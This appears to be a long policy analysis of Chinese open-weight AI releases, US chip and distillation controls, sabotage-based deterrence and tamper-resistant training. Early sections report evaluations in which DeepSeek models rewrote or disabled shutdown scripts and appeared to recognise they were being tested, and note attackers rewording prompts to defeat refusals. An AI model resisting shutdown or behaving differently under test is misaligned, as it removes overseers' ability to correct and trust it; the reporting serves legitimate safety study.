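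The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The testers ran the model with and without external guardrails, and compared it with its April predecessor, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models.

V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit flaws but couldn't carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems or with interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Its chemistry knowledge was extensive, though it had less knowledge of hazardous compounds than the strongest model in the comparison. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's, and it avoided persuading people on harmful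 topics more often than its predecessor but less often than the other models.

The results for loss of control were mixed. The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But in 40 per cent of the relevant cases tested without guardrails, it rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down. With guardrails, it did so in 12 per cent.

A month earlier, Fangcun AI, another Beijing safety group, had found something similar in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used only the public API. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying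 to finish its task, and Fangcun's researchers interpret it the same way. An operator who wants the model to stop can prevent much of this behaviour with a clear instruction, but has to think of giving one.

Both groups warn that the models often appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw this particularly often on its shutdown test, so the 40 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how V4 Pro behaves in ordinary use, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Hoje Macau reported that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found several leading Chinese and Western models could also recognise tests.

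Concordia warned mainly about safeguards. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. External guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to install them. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, adds that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

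These figures probably understate the risk, because Concordia tested the model only through an API. An attacker with the weights can retrain the model as well as reword the question.

Concordia isn't entirely independent. It has formal cooperation agreements with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Huawei, and in September it worked with Zhipu on a risk framework for open-weight models, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*. However, it published several findings unfavorable to DeepSeek, which is some reassurance about its independence.

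The assessment also exposes a gap in the December policy, because DeepSeek's levels sort models by ability, and the problem with V4 Pro was how easily its safeguards failed. If DeepSeek's own tests agreed with Concordia's, V4 Pro would be L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could publish it without asking the committee. Yet Concordia concluded that a model with weaker dangerous abilities isn't necessarily safer to deploy.

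### Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Zhipu

The other four developers took practical measures. Ding and Anderson described them for Bloomberg in mid-November 2026.

Alibaba did not publish the weights of the newest version of its flagship Qwen model. Qwen had been among the most downloaded families of open-weight models in the world. Alibaba can supervise everyone who uses the new flagship, but anyone can still adapt the older Qwen models.

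Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent also had two outside firms, Fangcun and Alice, test Hy4 before release. One way to weaken a model's hacking ability is to leave material on offensive hacking out of its training. That should last longer than training it to refuse, because a user who removes the refusals still has a model that knows less about hacking. Fangcun's founder, Xiaojian Li, called the method a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". He had worked for Tencent on Hy4, so he isn't a neutral judge. Ding and Anderson give no test scores for either model, so it is hard to say how much hacking ability the models lost.

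The method also hinders defenders, who must find a flaw before they can repair it and need some of the same skills as attackers to do so. The new Chinese models reportedly have better defensive abilities and weaker offensive ones. If that is right, a security team could use them for much of its work but might still need a stronger model to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Zhipu carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems. It evidently left the model's hacking abilities in place, since GLM-5.3 still led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. The warnings helped only the organisations that Zhipu contacted, and only if they fixed the weaknesses.

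Moonshot's reversal was the quickest. In July it published K3 with safeguards that did not stop British and American testers from using it for attacks. Within about four months it released its next major version, whose hacking skills it had deliberately weakened. No member of any regime had offered Moonshot anything in return. This is evidence against the assumption that outsiders will always use whatever freedom they have. But none of the four developers gave up any general capability, and a company loses few paying customers by making its model slightly worse at hacking.

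### Openness and control in Beijing

The Chinese government has encouraged open models while preparing to limit some of them. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

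Open models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad, but they also worry officials for reasons beyond the dangers in DeepSeek's policy. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, which summarises a New York Times report, Beijing fears that criminals or terrorists could use the models against China, and that users could get round the censorship filters or feed chatbots manipulated data to make them give politically subversive answers. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the newspaper that if the models really became dangerous, the Communist Party would never let companies publish them without limits.

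In October, the Commerce Ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the deployment abroad of language models that the authorities consider "world-leading". If that means the best in the world, the rule will rarely apply while Chinese developers trail American ones, but if it means among the best, K3 would probably have qualified in July.

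A rule on exports would restrict open weights too, because in practice a developer that may not export a model can't publish its weights. A file on a public website is available in every country, and even if a site served only China, a Chinese user could easily pass on a copy.

China is also preparing domestic safety rules. In early November the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and wanted security built in during development. The same month, the government warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival, Hoje Macau reported. The new standards could eventually do more than the export rules to change how Chinese companies train models, depending on what they require and who enforces them.

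### Why would they do it?

Concern about safety at least partly explains this restraint. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. The timing also fits this explanation. In August, DeepSeek released a much safer V4 Pro and Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3, so neither was responding to October's draft. They could still have been responding to earlier hints from officials.

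State pressure could well explain the later measures. Tencent released the weaker Hy4 weeks after the draft appeared, and a company that expects a ban on exporting hacking tools has a reason to make its model worse at hacking. Charles Li, of the security firm TeamT5, thinks that Beijing increasingly regards hacking abilities as strategic assets. If he is right, the government may want to keep the strongest hacking models for its own use, which would not protect anyone it used them against.

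Commercial interest best explains Alibaba's decision to keep the weights. If the company had worried only about hacking, it could have removed the model's hacking skills and published the rest, as Tencent did. Keeping the weights means that customers who want the full model have to pay Alibaba. DeepSeek has a different commercial reason to look careful. It recently raised about 15 billion dollars, and the United States, Australia and the Czech Republic restrict or ban its use on government systems, according to ynet's *גם בסין מתחילים לדאוג*. An outside assessment might reassure investors and foreign customers, although one that reports resistance to shutdown is less reassuring.

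Fear of sanctions is a weaker explanation. Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July, but the American complaint was about distillation and smuggled chips, and reducing a model's hacking skills would address neither. None of the developers in Ding and Anderson's report gives sanctions as a reason. The threat may still have made Chinese companies keener to avoid being linked to the next large attack, especially after CrowdStrike traced a campaign against organisations in 14 countries to hackers who used DeepSeek.

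The motives affect how long the limits will last. A company that keeps its weights private to earn money will publish them again if openness becomes more profitable. A limit set by Chinese law would bind every developer in the country, including those that care least about safety, but the government could lift it or exempt its own agencies without consulting anyone abroad.

### A limit on exports is not a limit on development

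If the draft becomes law, a Chinese company that trains a model the Commerce Ministry calls world-leading couldn't publish the weights and might not be able to sell access abroad. It could still sell the model in China, use it to help write the next one, and start the next training run on schedule. The law therefore wouldn't change the catch-up calculation for members who slow down, which depends on how fast the outsider trains better models, not on who may use them.

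A Chinese export rule also wouldn't cut Chinese developers off from the help they get from abroad (distilled answers, proven methods and chips), because it would cover only what leaves China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

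DeepSeek illustrated the difference that week, when it was preparing to be more careful about publishing its strongest models while making it easier for the whole Chinese industry to run its own. On 1 December, two days before it published its policy, it released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash for large numbers of users on Huawei's newest AI chips. By DeepSeek's figures, reported in Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*, a Huawei chip earned only about 37 per cent as much per hour as an unnamed competitor's, but other Chinese companies can now use the code to depend less on Nvidia.

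An export limit could indirectly slow development somewhat. The company would lose foreign customers, and with them some of the money for its next model. Smaller developers, including Chinese ones, could no longer build on the published weights. American companies also study Chinese open models and would learn less from them. These effects would mostly slow developers who are already behind. The strongest Chinese developers would lose some income but keep their staff, chips and methods.

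Members would also find it harder to know how strong their rivals were. American and British testers could examine K3 within a week of its launch because Moonshot offered it to users abroad, and they could test it more fully once they had the weights. If Beijing forbids foreign access and open weights for its best models, people will download fewer dangerous models, but foreign governments will have to estimate how far ahead the strongest outsider is from whatever China chooses to show them.

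## What can members do about outsiders that refuse?

If an outsider refuses to join a regime, members can try to slow it by denying it chips and rented computing power, stopping it from learning from their models, and restricting its trade. Some proposals go as far as sabotaging its data centres. The US government already uses the milder measures against Chinese developers, though not to enforce a restraint regime. The Chinese developers that limited their releases in 2026 did not agree to train their next models more slowly.

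### Computing power for rent

Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to ship their most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. American companies profited too, and in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle and Google.

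The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought a rule on such rentals into force on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of computing power ("total processing performance") to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which count as 15,824 units each.

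Data centres that share work count as one, and renting through an intermediary counts as renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An operator that already has the chips also needs permission if it starts to serve such a customer above the limit. Suppliers must find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator won't tell them, BIS will presume the suppliers knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

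VOA reported that operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will decide on applications case by case. The rule therefore takes effect more slowly than a ban would and leaves room for exceptions.

The first reports of its effect nevertheless came within a week. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, said that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The model was behind schedule, and the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power abroad, expected to take twelve months or more between major models, rather than six, if it lost all of that supply. Kimi K4 would normally be due in January 2027, but one source now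 expected it around the middle of the year.

If each new model brings the same improvement as before, doubling the interval between models halves the outsider's speed. Moonshot would then need eight months instead of four to catch up with members that had stopped, and it would never catch up with members that had slowed to half speed. That is a large effect for a rule about renting chips, but the forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, and BIS may grant some licences.

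The limit also leaves room for sizeable training runs. Under the chip-speed assumptions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 750 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. The same chips could match the training of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, in about two months. A company could also rent that many chips in each of several unconnected data centres. It couldn't train one huge model that way, but it could run experiments and generate training data.

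Moonshot is looking for more computing power in Europe. The rule applies there too, so American officials will depend on European operators to check their customers honestly.

A court might also overturn the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because nobody ships anything to the user. BIS also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals.

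### Can Huawei's chips fill the gap?

Chinese developers that can't rent Nvidia's chips will have to train on Chinese ones. DeepSeek's experience in 2025 suggests that this is hard. Officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1, and it tried to train its next model on them. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run, according to Finansavisen's *Financial Times* (2025), a Norwegian summary of the British newspaper's report. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for running the finished model. People in the industry complained that Chinese chips were unstable, exchanged data slowly and came with poor software. (The chips weren't the only cause of the delay, since labelling the data had also taken longer than expected.)

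One failed attempt doesn't show that training on Huawei's chips is impossible. Huawei reported the same year that it had trained its own 135-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra, on 8,192 Ascend chips. It also began linking 384 of its newer chips into a single system. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis judged this system better than a comparable Nvidia system on some measures. Zhipu and DeepSeek have since worked with Huawei on systems for training. Better model designs can also make up for some of the missing chips. Zhipu claims that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November 2026, performs as well as models three or four times its size.

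Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems could sustain long training runs. He expects the rule to affect Moonshot and Alibaba most, because they rely more than their rivals on Nvidia chips abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects American models to extend their lead in the near term, but thinks China's industry could become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, this measure will be effective for only a few years, and each use gives outsiders another reason to make their own chips.

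### Closing the door to distillation

Members can act against distillation without waiting for chip deliveries or licences. A developer can check who opens an account, block users who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, and hide the reasoning behind its model's answers. Chan expects this to affect some Chinese developers sooner than the chip rule will. These developers use other models' answers mostly in post-training, the stage that refines a model between major releases, whereas the chip rule mainly affects the huge initial training runs.

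In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Copying may not have grown twelvefold, because the two reports cover different developers and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the September total would be about 200 billion tokens, fifty times what Epoch AI considers enough to distil a reasoning model.

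Moonshot disputes that K3's gains came from distillation, and OpenAI accuses people associated with Moonshot, which leaves open whether the company directed them. Only the American developers have the account records, so others can't easily check whether they are blaming the right people. These developers also compete with the companies they accuse. It is also uncertain how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

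The best evidence that distillation mattered is that better safeguards against it slowed both Zhipu and Moonshot, according to the Business Times' sources. They also said that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. A member's safeguards therefore achieve little if an outsider can learn almost as much from another member's model. A regime could require common checks on customers and let members warn each other about suspicious accounts. Those checks would inconvenience honest customers, and if developers hid their models' reasoning, researchers would lose access to it too.

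No such check applies to published weights. An outsider can run a copy of Kimi K3 and train on any number of its answers, so these measures protect only the capabilities that open models don't yet have.

### Blacklists and sanctions

Suppliers need a licence to sell most American technology to foreign companies and organisations on the US Entity List, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's armed forces. That July, Zhipu released GLM-4.5 and said it could run on just eight Nvidia H20 chips. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released 17 months after the listing, was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. The listing might have slowed Zhipu, but it clearly didn't keep the company from being one of the leading open developers.

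Financial sanctions, which Bessent threatened to impose on Moonshot in July 2026, are more severe. They would freeze any assets the company has in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, and many foreign banks would also drop it to protect their own American business. A government can impose sanctions overnight, but the target loses customers, investors and suppliers more gradually, and a company that earns most of its money in China may lose little. Sanctions also can't recall a published model, so they are more useful as a threat before publication than as a punishment afterwards. The threat can work only if the company knows what it must do to avoid sanctions.

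Governments can also pressure countries that help an outsider. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and new Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shortly before, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

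A determined government can hold out even when nearly everyone joins the sanctions. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, UN sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

### The MIRI draft's treatment of non-members

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty combines these economic measures and adds force. It would deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. Even selling them ordinary advanced chips would need approval from the treaty's technical body. The draft defines an advanced chip as any made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which would include the processors in most smartphones. Members could buy AI chips from each other under supervision, but would need the Executive Council's agreement to buy chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

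The draft is more lenient than the American rule in one respect. A company from a non-member country could still rent chips in a member country, because inspectors would monitor what it did with them. The commentary says that members could also ban these rentals, and block access to AI models, if they had to.

The draft relies mainly on members' own intelligence services to find secret projects. It encourages members to watch non-members but doesn't require it. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that spies could probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

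Under the draft, members with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence should normally first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These must be necessary and proportionate. A member that acts must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

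A member that leaves the treaty would face the same measures. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. A member would therefore lose far more by leaving than it would under the arms treaties that inspired the draft, and a cautious government might refuse to join for that reason.

The draft's legal basis for force is weak. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike first. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other, but a non-member has made no such promise and may treat a strike as an act of war. The review is also weak because the United States or China could veto a council finding that its own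 strike was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, which became public in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They say a precedent shows only that states can take such a step, not that it will work. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed and later installed thousands more.

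### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage could also happen without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate them, and that knowing this would deter every power from trying to build one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

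*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this threat as a possible default outcome, with sabotage escalating from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or chip supplies. The balance is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it.

In a nuclear standoff, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, but in MAIM a state strikes before the dangerous model exists, so it has to decide when a project has gone too far. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line and AI development has no such line. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a project crosses the line when AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. They add that a vague threat can still deter, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack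 on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But a rival can approach full autonomy gradually, by giving its systems a little more of the work each month. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development under human supervision, and it is hard to say at what share a foreign government should attack.

Critics also doubt that rivals would notice in time. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give it months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier warning signs. Nobody has observed such a process, so there is little evidence for either estimate. A state could also hide a project by putting its chips underground or spreading a training run over many small sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's data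 centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would cost a state money and slow it down in the race. That answer is good for now, but as algorithms improve, a project will need fewer chips and become easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that this kind of deterrence would probably be temporary.

The threat may not deter much even if rivals can carry it out. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth *V* to a state, that the project costs *C*, and that it has a probability *p* of surviving sabotage. The state will go ahead whenever

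*p* × *V* > *C*.

If world leadership in AI is worth a hundred times the cost of the project, the attempt is worthwhile even if the project has only a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the project, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting it. They also expect that a state facing such a response would not really press on at any cost. Their reply concedes part of the objection, because a threat that only slows a rival raises the cost of its project more than it deters it, unlike mutual assured destruction. Slowing the rival might still be enough for a restraint regime.

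The most serious danger is war. A government might misread its intelligence and bomb a harmless data centre, or its cyberattack might do more damage than it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates these risks, and that their proposals for clear steps, regular talks and inspections would reduce them. They are right that an unregulated race is dangerous, but their plan works only if both sides understand it in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* argues that core governments would need to share basic beliefs about AI before threats of attack could slow anyone without escalation. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, for example, will see an attack on its data centres as aggression.

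Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then another 60 per cent that the United States would back down:

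0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent.

These are one analyst's guesses, but the multiplication shows how much has to go right.

Delaney also notes that supporters of this approach might want data centres to have less than the best possible security, so that rivals can see inside them and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Weaker security would undermine a restraint regime, because a rival that can break in to sabotage a model can also steal its weights. Sabotage also suits a race between two superpowers better than the cases that have caused alarm. Nobody has proposed bombing Moonshot for training a model a few months behind the frontier, and once it had published K3's weights, destroying its servers would have changed little.

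### Who bears the cost?

Every member benefits when an outsider slows down, whether or not it helped enforce the rules. Suppose a regime has ten members. A member that enforces the rules loses 3 units in trade and gives each of the ten members, including itself, 1 unit of security. If all ten enforce the rules, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. A member that quietly keeps trading while the other nine enforce them gains 9. If all ten keep trading for that reason, none of them gains anything.

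The November rule distributes the cost unevenly. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Local data centres may therefore lose business that American companies can keep. Nvidia is also losing sales, since it has reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. A regime that wanted these countries' lasting cooperation could compensate them, or let their data centres serve Chinese companies under inspection.

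Chips are easier to control than rented computing power because so few companies can make them. If ASML sold its best chipmaking machines to an outsider, everyone would know who had defeated the ban. Hundreds of companies rent out computing power, so each can tell itself that its own contract makes no difference.

Enforcement is even harder when the outsider is a friend. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001 because it wanted their help after the attacks of 11 September. It has never punished Israel for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a French or Japanese company refused to join an AI regime, the United States would probably treat it more gently than it treats Moonshot. The MIRI draft requires members to restrict sales to every non-member, friendly or not, but lets them choose whether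 to spy on or attack one. In practice, those more expensive and dangerous tasks would fall to the United States and China, each of which has friends to protect.

### Restraint or advantage?

A chip ban has the same effect on an outsider's data centres whether members use it to stop the outsider from undermining an agreement under which they have slowed down, or to help themselves win a race.

The November rule is hard to defend as a measure of restraint. It depends mainly on where a company has its headquarters, and a Chinese developer can't escape it by testing its models or keeping their weights private. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and eight months later the United States put it on the Entity List. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, has said American laboratories must keep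 their lead. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, American companies would face the same training limits as everyone else, and a country could end the chip ban by joining.

American calls for caution are open to the same doubt. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, described the timing of the calls for a slower pace as "very suspicious", because cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She believes the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial worries. If so, even a sincere proposal will look self-serving in Beijing.

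A longer lead serves restraint only if members use the extra time for precautions. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and chip controls halve their speed. If American developers continue at full speed, the gap grows to 13 months after a year, and the controls have only helped them win. If they also slow to half speed, the gap stays at seven months and both sides reach dangerous capabilities later. An outsider could see the difference in the published measurements, but only after a year under the controls. Members who want to convince it sooner that the controls are meant for restraint would have to limit their own training first, let outsiders verify the limits, and say exactly what would end the controls.

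## What can be done before and after dangerous weights are published?

Chip controls and sanctions can slow an outsider's next model, but they do nothing about one it has already trained. The outsider can still test, change or withhold that model until it publishes the weights. After that, governments and companies can only prepare for misuse and make the copies harder to use.

### What a release gate has to test

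A *release gate* is a test or approval that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights. Testers can count filters and refusals as safeguards if the model will only be hosted, but not if its weights will be published, because users can then remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that Hugging Face already offers thousands of open models without their safeguards, and that removing them takes little money or skill.

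The testers should therefore treat the model as an attacker would. They should remove its refusals, train it further on material about the danger in question, and give it tools for searching and running commands. If the model is still too weak to do serious harm, the developer can publish it.

OpenAI did some of this in 2025. It delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July for more safety tests, trained a copy to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without reporting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues.

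Few Chinese developers publish such results. SemiAnalysis looked for them in 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety results for 31 releases, only nine of which had results by the day of launch, according to Arab 48 (2026), citing Reuters. The companies may have run other tests privately, but a restraint regime couldn't rely on those. Even under DeepSeek's new gate, the most important finding stays in an internal record.

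Unlike publishing weights, staged access lets a developer stop or go back. The developer might first offer a model to a few vetted organisations, then sell access to the public, and publish the weights last, if at all. Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected partners under Project Glasswing. The aim was to reduce misuse and give cybersecurity systems time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. But vetting can exclude useful people. Foerster told Hall that academics who study how to attack systems find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence.

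Moonshot also in effect staged its release of Kimi K3, since the weights came out eleven days after launch, but it had fixed that date in advance. With a release gate, the developer would set the date for publishing the weights only after the testers had finished.

### What the EU requires of open models

The European Union's AI Act is the closest law to a release gate, although developers don't need official approval before they publish. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to this category. Mondaq explains that the relevant factors include a model's abilities and reach, how the developer distributes it, and whether users can remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights can therefore count towards systemic risk.

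Developers of such models must evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, even if they publish the weights under a free licence. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would fall below the automatic threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K3 may exceed it. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 20 trillion tokens, so the model would pass the threshold if it used more than about 83 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

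Under the EU AI Act, a non-European developer that places a model with systemic risk on the European market must appoint a representative in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that a company never releases to the public.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. These powers matter most to developers with European customers, and Chinese developers increasingly have such customers. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary, European companies are adopting Chinese open models to save money and avoid depending on American suppliers, and Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its software.

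A developer that publishes weights on an American website and earns nothing in Europe has much less to fear from a fine. The European Commission can also order a company to recall a model, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The rules are weaker still for people who modify a model. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, they generally take on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so people who do it generally don't take on those duties.

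### Can developers make weights harder to misuse?

Developers could publish more models safely if the weights resisted tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that when developers add safeguards after the main training run, attackers have consistently undone them with only dozens of steps of further training. A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

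In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of it. For the others, a filter picked out documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The strictest version discarded all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of them and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

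The filtered models did no better than chance on one kind of question about dangerous biology, with no loss of general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

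But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or let them search for it. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of such material, helped prevent this. No model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

The experiment also used small, fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology, so it is weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, since an attacker who can manage 100 steps of training can usually manage thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

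By the usual rule of thumb, the attack required

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about 1/1,800 of the original training.

Several groups built on this work in 2026. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. These figures measure how much filtering weakened the model in medicine, not how hard it would be to restore that ability with further training.

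Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how hard it is to teach a model knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. They removed medical documents and, at intervals during training, used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, which one H100 chip could process in under a minute.

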